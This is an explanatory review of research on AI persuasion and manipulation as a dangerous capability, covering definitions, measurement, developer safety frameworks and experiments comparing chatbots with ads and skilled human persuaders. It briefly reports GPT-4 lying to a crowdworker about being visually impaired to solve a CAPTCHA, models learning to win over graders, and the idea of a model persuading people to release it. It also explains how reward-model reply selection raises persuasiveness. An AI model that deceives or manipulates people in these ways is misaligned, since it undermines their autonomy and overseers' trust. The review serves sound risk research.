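# AI persuasion and manipulation as a dangerous capability: the evidence, the speed of harm, and social defences

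## What are persuasion and manipulation, and when do they count as a dangerous capability?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change people's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. It mostly involves large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of human writing to produce text, and the chatbots that companies build on them. Hundreds of millions of people encounter AI-generated content every day in chat assistants, social media, customer service and companion apps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Much of this content's influence is harmless or even useful. The worry is that someone could use the same systems to influence large numbers of people against their interests or without their knowledge.

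Developers disagree about how serious a danger this is. Google DeepMind lists "harmful manipulation" among the severe risks it tracks, but argues for lighter security against it than against some of the others. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025.

Persuasion can change a person's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. A belief is something the person takes to be true, for instance that a universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) would lead people to work less. An attitude is how far the person favours or opposes something, such as the payment itself. Behaviour is what the person does about it, such as signing a petition, giving money or voting. One can change without the others. Someone may stop believing that the payment would lead people to work less and still oppose it because of its cost, or come to favour it and never act on that opinion. Most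 experiments ask participants how far they agree with a statement, which is closer to an attitude, although researchers often call the answers beliefs.

### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish persuasion from other forms of influence such as coercion, which works through threats or other irresistible incentives, and exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances. A person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion. The paper divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation. Real conversations often contain both. For example, a fitness coach may cite the proven health benefits of exercise and also shame the client about their body.

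Researchers define persuasion more or less broadly. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, so he treats manipulation as separate (Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*). In the wider sense, persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, by fair or unfair means, and manipulation is the part of it that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. The wider sense suits the experiments better because a model instructed to change someone's mind is likely to mix fair and unfair methods. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, adopt it for that reason.

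The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews philosophers' main attempts to define manipulation more exactly, and the difficulties with each. Some definitions say that the manipulator tricks the target into a false belief or, in broader versions, into a misplaced emotion or a lopsided pattern of attention, as Iago does to Othello. But nagging and peer pressure also seem manipulative, and neither requires a false belief. The philosopher Joel Rudinow therefore proposed in 1978 that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness of the target, which covers emotional blackmail. His definition doesn't explain what these two methods have in common.

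Other definitions describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. In an influential version, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate because patients are more likely to agree to the operation when they hear the first figure. It doesn't fit guilt trips well, since the victim usually sees what is going on. But a definition that covered every non-rational influence would be too broad, because graphic warnings about smoking would count as manipulation. Some philosophers have concluded that no exact definition exists, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an approximate one is enough for writing law.

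El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use a working definition that draws on several of these. They call a model's output manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do, if it does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and if it is likely to damage the quality or independence of their decision-making.

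True but one-sided facts are hard to classify as rational persuasion or manipulation. Suppose a chatbot argues for a basic income with correct figures but leaves out all the studies that point the other way. The user can check each statement and find nothing wrong, yet comes away with a false picture of the evidence. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as their example of a case with no clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation. Much depends on what the user thinks the chatbot is doing. People expect a campaigner to present one side and can allow for it, but when an adviser seems neutral, nothing prompts them to look for the other side. For the same reason, it matters whether a chatbot argues openly for a position (overt persuasion) or slips its case into conversations about something else without disclosing it (covert persuasion).

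The hard case is also common. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared eight sets of instructions for persuading people, and the model was most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence.

### How researchers measure an effect

Suppose a group of people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for it, and then rate it again. Their average rises from 40 to 55. Some of that 15-point rise would have happened without the chatbot, because people also change their ratings after thinking again, hearing the day's news, or just being asked the same question twice. A control group, which has no persuasive conversation, shows the size of this drift. If its average rises from 40 to 42, the drift is 2 points and the chatbot's effect is 13.

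The subtraction is fair only if the two groups were alike at the start. Researchers therefore assign participants to groups at random, so that age, politics, stubbornness and everything else differ between the groups only by chance. Because random assignment also makes the starting scores nearly equal, Hackenburg and colleagues compare the averages after the conversation, which gives the same answer in the example (55 minus 42).

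The measured effect depends on what the control group does. In the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), the control group also chatted with a bot, but about their impressions of autumn. Such an active control rules out the possibility that merely talking to an AI moved opinions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which the control group instead read information cards that favoured one side, so the results show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. If readers of such cards had moved from 40 to 48 in the example above, the chatbot's measured effect would have been 7 points instead of 13.

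Studies report effects in different units, which explains some of the disagreement between headlines. A percentage-point effect is usually the average shift on a 0–100 agreement scale compared with the control group, but on a yes-or-no question it is the change in the share of people who answer yes. A standard deviation measures how widely opinions spread around their average. Dividing a shift by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If the ratings in the example had a standard deviation of 30 points, the 13-point effect would be 0.43 standard deviations.

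The same persuasive effect can look much larger or smaller depending on the unit used to report it. Velez and colleagues found that a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved participants by 0.49 points on a five-point scale built from three questions, or 0.36 standard deviations. That is about 12 points on a 0–100 scale. When they treated one of the three questions as a hypothetical ballot, counting supporters as votes in favour and everyone else as votes against, the shift was 21 percentage points. A yes-or-no count can produce a larger figure because people who are already close to supporting a policy need to change their opinion only slightly to be counted as in favour.

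Outside the laboratory, many of the people a persuader targets never receive the message. An intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to be persuaded, including those people. Velez and colleagues also assigned some participants to a chatbot that covertly argued about basic income over eight weeks, whenever a conversation gave it an opening. The subject never came up for 40% of them. The intent-to-treat effect was 0.034 standard deviations. If the unreached 40% did not change at all, the effect among the rest was about 0.057. Someone deciding whether to run or ban a covert campaign needs the intent-to-treat effect. The larger estimate is closer to what a paid conversation in a survey measures, since almost everyone assigned to talk does so.

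These figures don't measure whether the model reasoned with people or tricked them. Akbulut and colleagues call their own measure "persuasive efficacy" because participants may have responded to fair arguments, manipulative ones, or both. They separately count manipulative tactics in the model's messages, which they call its "propensity". They use propensity as a proxy for process harm, which manipulation does even when it fails, because it attacks a person's ability to decide for themselves. Efficacy is their proxy for outcome harm, which occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the person is worse off. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to.

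To measure more than opinions, Akbulut and colleagues also gave participants two tasks after the conversation, both with real consequences. In one they asked for a commitment in principle, and the other involved money.

### Who might use the capability

The most familiar threat is an outside user who uses another organisation's model to persuade or manipulate people. The user could be a political campaign, a government spreading propaganda at home or abroad, or a fraudster. Jones and Bergen describe how an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent $25 million to criminals who had used generative AI to pose as the firm's chief financial officer. They also point to slower schemes, such as romance scams, in which a scammer could use a model to keep up a relationship for weeks before asking for money.

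The company that runs the chatbot, by contrast, can reach every user without having to find an audience. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the fear that a company could alter a chatbot's instructions or training to steer what millions of people believe. The motive could also be commercial, since a company that depends on advertising has reason to work sponsored content into its chatbot's answers. Account bans and refusals can stop an outside user, but not the company that controls them.

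The remaining possibility is a model that pursues aims neither its developer nor its user chose. This requires no assumption about consciousness. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) speak of intent where a system's behaviour reflects some process of planning towards an objective. They write that manipulation could also arise without any designer wanting it, since a model may copy it from human writing or training may reward it. If developers train a model on human approval, answers that merely seem helpful can be rewarded as much as answers that are helpful, and the model learns to win over the people who grade it. Jones and Bergen add that persuasion is useful for almost any goal, since a persuasive system can get people to do part of its work, give it resources or release it before it is safe. They mention an early example in which OpenAI's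 GPT-4 asked a crowdworker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) and, when the worker asked why, produced a message claiming to be a visually impaired person.

### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a framework.

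"Dangerous capability" has a narrower meaning in these documents than in ordinary speech. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, lists "strong manipulation skills" as an example alongside offensive hacking. The paper distinguishes tests of whether a model could do severe harm from tests of whether it tends to use its abilities that way. Only the first kind determines whether a capability is dangerous, so a model can have a dangerous capability even if its maker never wanted it and the model behaves well in normal use. This distinction is needed for persuasion because a model could use the same skill to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory or into giving up smoking, or, as Simon observes, to swindle them or steer their vote.

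Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds called critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A 13-point shift in a survey would not meet this threshold without evidence that the effect is reliable, changes what people do, and would lead to severe harm. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

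Reaching a capability level calls for two kinds of precaution. Deployment mitigations guard against misuse of a released model, and include training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it and closing accounts. Security mitigations protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft or alteration. Deployment mitigations depend heavily on security, because anyone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards and run the model where its developer cannot monitor it.

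## How far can one conversation with a model move opinions?

In early experiments, language models persuaded people, apparently about as well as human writers and speakers did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined studies that directly compared the two. By May 2025 only seven studies met its criteria, with 17,422 participants and twelve comparisons in total. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

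The studies behind this average differed widely. They covered vaccination, propaganda, public policy and a quiz, and while some measured changes of opinion, others only asked people how convincing a message seemed. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation in the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025. In seven of the twelve, the model wrote one fixed message instead of holding a conversation. When they adjusted for model, topic and format together, conversations did much better than single messages, although they warn that twelve data points are too few for an analysis with so many factors. The finding of parity with humans therefore applies to older models, which mostly wrote short texts.

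### Elections in three countries

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot could change people's preferences in a US presidential election, which are very hard to move. The researchers recruited 2,306 Americans online in late August and early September 2024. Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 0–100 scale and named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot, which argued for one of the candidates, chosen at random. The researchers gave the chatbot each person's preference and likelihood of voting, and told it to be respectful, rely on facts and answer objections thoughtfully. Its second goal was to encourage its own candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting.

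Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers had told them it was neutral and non-judgemental, and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. The experiment was therefore closer to covert persuasion than a debate with an open campaigner would be.

The conversations moved preferences by about 2 to 3 points towards the chatbot's candidate, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary by two political communication researchers who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*. Talking about policies worked better than talking about the candidates' personalities. People who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved furthest. The pro-Harris chatbot shifted likely Trump voters by 3.9 points in about six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think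 tank. Opponents moved further than supporters partly because most supporters had already placed themselves at or near the end of the scale and had little room to move.

A Trump supporter who moves from 98 to 94 will still vote for Trump, so Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election happened that day. The share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. These figures compare answers before and after the conversation, and no group chatted about a neutral subject, so some of the movement could be drift. Comparing the two groups removes drift that affects both alike, and the share choosing Harris was 3.1 points higher after the pro-Harris conversations than after the pro-Trump ones. This difference combines the effects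 of two chatbots arguing for opposite candidates, so neither alone moved voters that far.

The effects were much larger elsewhere. The team repeated the experiment with about 1,500 people before the 2025 Canadian federal election and about 2,100 before that year's Polish presidential election. Among those who had not initially supported the chatbot's candidate, the share choosing that candidate rose by roughly 10 percentage points. The largest shifts came in a smaller experiment in Massachusetts, where 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs and the effects reached 10 points or more on the 0–100 scale.

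Lin and colleagues offer several explanations for the small American effect. Voters had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris. Opinions may also have less room to move in a contest between two parties than in one between several. And the American chatbot may have been less persuasive because it tried to win over its candidate's opponents while also discouraging them from voting. The experiments cannot separate these explanations. The first fits the pattern of results best, because the effect was smallest for two of the most familiar politicians in the world and largest for a state ballot measure that few people had probably thought much about.

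In Canada and Poland, the researchers also forbade some of the chatbots to use facts and evidence, and these were clearly less persuasive. In Poland, forbidding the chatbot to tailor its arguments to the person made no detectable difference. The chatbots' claims were not always accurate, and in all three countries those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those on the other side, although the researchers had instructed both to be fact-based.

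### Comparison with campaign advertising

Political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai. Even the American result is large by comparison. AEI describes the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters as roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. That comparison favours the chatbot because it sets the group that moved furthest against an average for advertisements. David Rand, a senior author of the study, called the shift "not a huge effect" in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, but said it was substantially bigger than he would expect from video advertisements. In a passage added after peer review, Lin and colleagues wrote that their effects were not that much larger than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the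 US. They also cautioned that people who join survey panels and choose to take part in a study involving AI may be easier to persuade than other people.

The advertising figures in this comparison came from earlier experiments with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) improved on the comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* by testing chatbots and an advertisement in the same experiment. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

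In the first, in August 2025, one issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fee that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate arguing in favour, and others chatted with one of four models. A control group watched a non-political video. The advocate's video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average.

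The other issue was whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The chatbots argued against the increase and moved a net 13.6% of participants to their side. The researchers had meant to include an advertisement again, but a technical fault turned it into a blank page. They instead used a result from one of their earlier experiments, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, which gave an effect of 5.9 points for the advertisement. The immigration result is more trustworthy because random assignment made the groups comparable, although the chatbots' lead looks bigger on the minimum wage.

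An advertisement moved 13.5% of people in this experiment, but advertisements move less than 1% of votes in elections. The two figures measure different things. Chen and colleagues asked about a policy rather than a vote, immediately after the video, and counted everyone who moved from opposition or indifference to support. Their participants were also paid to take part, while television viewers can leave the room. All of this applies to the chatbots too, so a 20-point effect in a survey is a poor guide to what a chatbot would do in an election. The ratio of the chatbot's effect to the advertisement's is more informative.

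The ratio compares a whole conversation with a whole advertisement, not one minute of each. The typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot, so it probably took much longer than a one-minute video. A campaign can also show an advertisement to people who never asked for it, whereas a chatbot needs someone who is willing to talk. Lin and colleagues expect that getting voters, especially opponents, to talk to a chatbot will be a major challenge.

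In the team's earlier experiment, which Hölbling and colleagues had included among their seven studies, an older Claude model did no better than human campaign material. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the newer models' greater general ability. This is plausible because the settings were very similar, but the older and newer models were tested in separate experiments.

The newer models also differed in how far they moved opinions. The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants, and the chatbot always argued against the person's existing view. Averaged over both issues, the effect was 18.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. The order was the same on each issue, and a Claude model had also come first in August. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 is fairly well established on the minimum wage,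 where the estimates are precise, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 were too close to rank.

The models' ranking also depended on their instructions. Half of the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used an instruction to rely on information. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 was ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 20.4 points to 17.4. With the information instruction, Claude rose to 20.3 and GPT-5 fell to 11.0. Finding out which model poses the greatest risk would require testing each with several instructions, because a malicious user can try several too.

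The developers' safeguards almost never stopped the models from trying to persuade people. In the first experiment, the models carried out the persuasion task in every conversation. In the second, the researchers recorded one refusal, when Claude discussed both sides of the argument instead.

### Comparison with skilled human persuaders

A person in conversation is a more demanding comparison than an advertisement, because a person can answer objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made this comparison, run between October 2025 and May 2026 with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, supported the work.

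In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text. Software randomly matched each participant with a human persuader, a model, or, in the control group, a model that talked about a neutral subject. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The researchers instructed the models, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, to persuade by providing information. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured opinion before and after the conversation as the average of three 0–100 ratings.

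The researchers sought strong human opponents and gave them reasons to try hard. They first recruited ordinary people online, then held a four-round persuasion tournament and invited back the winners. They also recruited debaters who had competed at world championship level and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for cash bonuses of £1,000. The debaters each had about five practice conversations, and the canvassers received the issues a week ahead and earned £140 an hour.

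| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead (points on the 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 6.0 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, the models moved opinion by about 14 points compared with the control group. The humans were also effective; canvassers, for example, moved opinion by 6.9 points. Selection and skill seem to have helped the humans, since the models' lead over each of the other human groups was smaller than their lead over ordinary people. But Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual human whose estimated effect exceeded the models' average.

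Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The data don't support the objection that the humans lost because they tried to compete on facts, where a model has an obvious advantage. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI led them by 6.0 points.

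In the second experiment, 43 elite debaters still finished about 4 points behind the AI that had beaten them, even with a coaching tool to prepare them for this particular opponent. The tool let them practise against the AI, look back over their own results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments in their conversations.

The rules of the chat may have worked against the humans. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep the human persuaders from using AI-generated text, and prevented them from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could keep a file of prepared answers and send one in seconds. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to, and a model that beats a stranger may not beat a friend or a family doctor. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians did not take part.

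Other limits apply to AI and humans alike, so they affect the size of the shift more than AI's lead over humans. Participants had volunteered for the study and earned about £12 an hour. They heard only one side of the issue, whereas in an election campaign the other side would reply. They also reported their own opinions, and may have answered partly to please the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues think this last explanation is unlikely, because a small part of AI's effect remained many months later.

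### What happens when the model has to write at human speed

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to send it, while the models wrote nearly 300 words and replied in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore added a restricted version of the AI that had to match the debaters' pace and length.

Slowing the replies was easy because the software could delay each one. Limiting their length was harder because the models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers changed the requested length every day to bring the overall average to the target. For example, if the target were 51 words and a model had averaged 60 halfway through the experiment, it would need to average 42 for the remaining half, so the next day's request would be 42. By the end, the restricted AI was averaging 55 words per message and 92 seconds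 between messages, almost the same as the debaters.

Under these conditions the AI lost about 4 points of its effect and did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and of how enjoyable the conversation was fell by about half as much.

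AI's lead in these experiments therefore seems to come from how much it can write in the time available. The best humans could match it when both had the same number of words and the same amount of time. The test doesn't show whether speed or length matters more, because the researchers restricted both together.

The lead is still real, because outside an experiment a campaign or a fraudster would use a chatbot at full speed. But the result suggests that the lead might shrink in spoken conversation, where a model cannot deliver 300 words in a second because the listener has to hear them one at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and they note that rapport and a speaker's standing may count for more face to face. They also point to recent studies in which video gave political messages only a small advantage over text, so humans might gain less from being seen and heard than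 one would expect.

### Asking for money

In the fourth experiment, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after the conversation and keep the rest. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers chose this charity so that the canvassers would have the best chance of winning. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistently persuasive model in the earlier experiments. The researchers instructed it to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, an approach that had worked in an earlier study of political action.

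Compared with a control group that talked to an AI about something unrelated, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors also gave more.

The gap of 14.7 pence is a firmer result than the multiple of three, because the canvassers' own effect is uncertain and could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI would have been about twice as effective as the canvassers near the top of that range and more than ten times as effective near the bottom, but it raised considerably more money in either case.

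Afterwards, participants rated their partner on several things that might lead people to give, such as stirring their emotions or helping them to plan a donation. They rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all of them, and also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. These ratings don't prove that the AI used all of those methods because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, people who have just been convinced may rate their partner higher on everything.

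The experiment shows that AI persuasion can change what people do as well as what they say in surveys. But the stakes were very low. The £1 was a bonus from the study, so nobody had to spend their own money, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that large or regular donations, or votes, may be harder to influence. The canvassers also worked by text, and most of them probably learned to raise money in other ways.

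## What makes a model persuasive?

Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest study of this question in *Science* in December 2025. British adults held text conversations with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The study collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, since many took part more than once. On average, a persuasive conversation had seven turns and lasted nine minutes.

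The researchers randomly assigned each participant an issue, a model and a set of persuasion instructions for the model. They also randomised whether the model received personal information about the participant. This design let them estimate the effect of each factor separately.

The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by about 9 points on the 0–100 scale. The table shows how much each factor added.

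| Change | Extra effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Sending the best of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Sending the best of several replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, could be chance |
| Instructing the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
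| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 |

### Larger models

Researchers often measure a model's scale by the amount of computation used in its initial training. Companies then train their models further to shape their behaviour, a step known as post-training, and rarely disclose the details. If a large commercial model is more persuasive than a small one, either its scale or its post-training could be responsible. To separate these effects, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open models, whose weights anyone can download, the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in initial training computation added 1.8 points to persuasiveness.

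Among models that their developers had post-trained, the researchers found no reliable relationship between scale and persuasion. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, while the August 2024 version, probably the same size, moved it by 8.6. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. According to the study's trend line, a gain as large as the one between the two GPT-4o versions would require about 100 times the computation of the largest models of the time. OpenAI's methods are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the post-training made the newer version more persuasive, or whether the company intended it.

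### Post-training for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion itself. In the first, they trained models to imitate 9,270 conversations that had changed people's opinions more than one would expect from their starting views and backgrounds. This made no detectable difference to how persuasive the models were. One possible reason is that many of these conversations succeeded because the participant happened to be open to persuasion that day, which a model cannot learn to imitate.

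The second method, reward modelling, worked better. It uses a separate model, called a reward model, to score another model's output. The researchers built theirs from 56,283 conversations in their first experiment, where they had measured how far each participant's opinion moved. They cut each conversation off after the first turn, after the second, and so on, and trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict the final change in opinion from each unfinished conversation. They also trained it to predict other things, such as the participant's next message, which helped keep it from memorising quirks of the training data.

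The reward model then helped choose replies in new conversations. For example, if a participant objects that a basic income would cost too much, the persuading model writes 12 possible replies. One might compare the cost with that of existing benefits, another might describe the results of a trial, and a third might express sympathy with the worry about taxes. The reward model predicts how persuasive each reply would be, and the software sends only the one with the highest score. The process repeats after each message from the participant. In the last experiment, the persuading model wrote 20 possible replies instead of 12.

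This method produced the study's largest proportional gain from post-training. It raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, by 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points. That made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It was also more persuasive than Llama-3.1-405B, which took about 50 times as much computation to train and had an effect of 7.6 points without a reward model.

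Commercial models gained much less from the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from. The method might have achieved more if the candidate replies had not all followed the same persuasion instructions. For example, the reward model could pick the best story but could not switch to statistics.

### Instructions

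A model's instructions are easy to change, and they mattered about as much as the reward model did for open models. The researchers compared eight versions. With the basic version, which only told the model to be as persuasive as possible, it moved opinion by 8.3 points. When told to lead with new facts, evidence and research findings, the model moved opinion by 10.6 points, 27% more.

Some well-known techniques from political psychology, including moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader first draws out the listener's views and experiences at length. These techniques may still work well when people use them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that listeners may see an AI as less empathetic, which would weaken methods that depend on empathy.

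### Information density

The researchers' main explanation for these differences is information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. For example, "Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month" counts as a claim, but "Many countries have tried this" is too vague. GPT-4o counted the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated closely with the average of two professional fact-checkers' counts (0.87, where 1 is the maximum).

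Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, with a correlation of 0.77. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation rests on only eight sets of instructions, so its true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99. But the same pattern appeared with the reward model, which raised both the number of claims and persuasion most in the open models. Across all the combinations of model, training and instructions, information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasive effect that the researchers could explain.

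The researchers assigned instructions at random, so they know that the information instruction caused the model to make more claims and to be more persuasive. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the instruction also told the model to cite experts, answer common misconceptions and build a logical case, and any of these could have helped.

Grok-3 is a clear exception to the pattern. Without the information instruction, it made about 10 more claims per conversation than the older GPT-4o. At 0.3 points per claim, it should have been about 3 points more persuasive. The actual difference was 0.5 points, which could be chance.

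The later experiments with debaters and canvassers strengthen the case for information density. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations from the first two experiments, some with human persuaders and some with AI, and found that the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effects. After adjusting for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and humans. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. These results fit the test in which the AI had to write at human speed and length, made far fewer claims and lost its lead.

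*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) is a more direct test of whether facts matter. A model argued against a conspiracy theory with Americans who believed it, under several sets of instructions. Belief fell by 11.6 points on a 0–100 scale when the model could only inform people and not try to persuade them, but by only 3.8 points when it had to persuade them without evidence or reasoned argument.

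This is the best evidence that facts and arguments cause the change, but it doesn't show that more of them are always better. In another version, the researchers asked the model to be brief, which roughly halved the length of its replies, and the effect did not weaken. A few facts that answer a person's own reasons for believing something may be enough. The two results can both be right, because the human-speed test cut replies much further, to about a fifth of their usual length, and also slowed them down.

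Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims might make a model more persuasive. Each claim may persuade a little, more claims may make it likelier that at least one matters to the listener, or people may take a long list of facts as a sign of a strong case. The last would count as manipulation on some definitions, because the listener responds to the length of the list instead of its content. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

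Information density also helps to explain why studies disagree about whether conversation makes a model more persuasive. In the *Science* study, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52%. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that short conversations with GPT-4 were no more persuasive than a single message. *Just the Facts* also found that one message addressing the person's own reasons remained effective without further conversation. Conversation may help mainly by giving the model room for more facts. The weakest method Argyle and colleagues tested was a conversation in which the model asked questions and introduced no new information.

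More recent models may put more claims into their messages without special effort by the user. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer chatbot with the same persuasion instructions made 2.9 times as many claims per message as the models in the *Science* study. The newer model is the most obvious explanation, but the comparison was not controlled.

Information density is mainly an explanation of changes in opinion. What moves people to act seems to be partly different.

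### The cost in accuracy

A model that makes more claims has more chances to get one wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate 466,769 claims for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared a sample of the ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of the claims did.

The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. With the information instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive version. The reward model reduced accuracy less, by about 2 percentage points among the open models.

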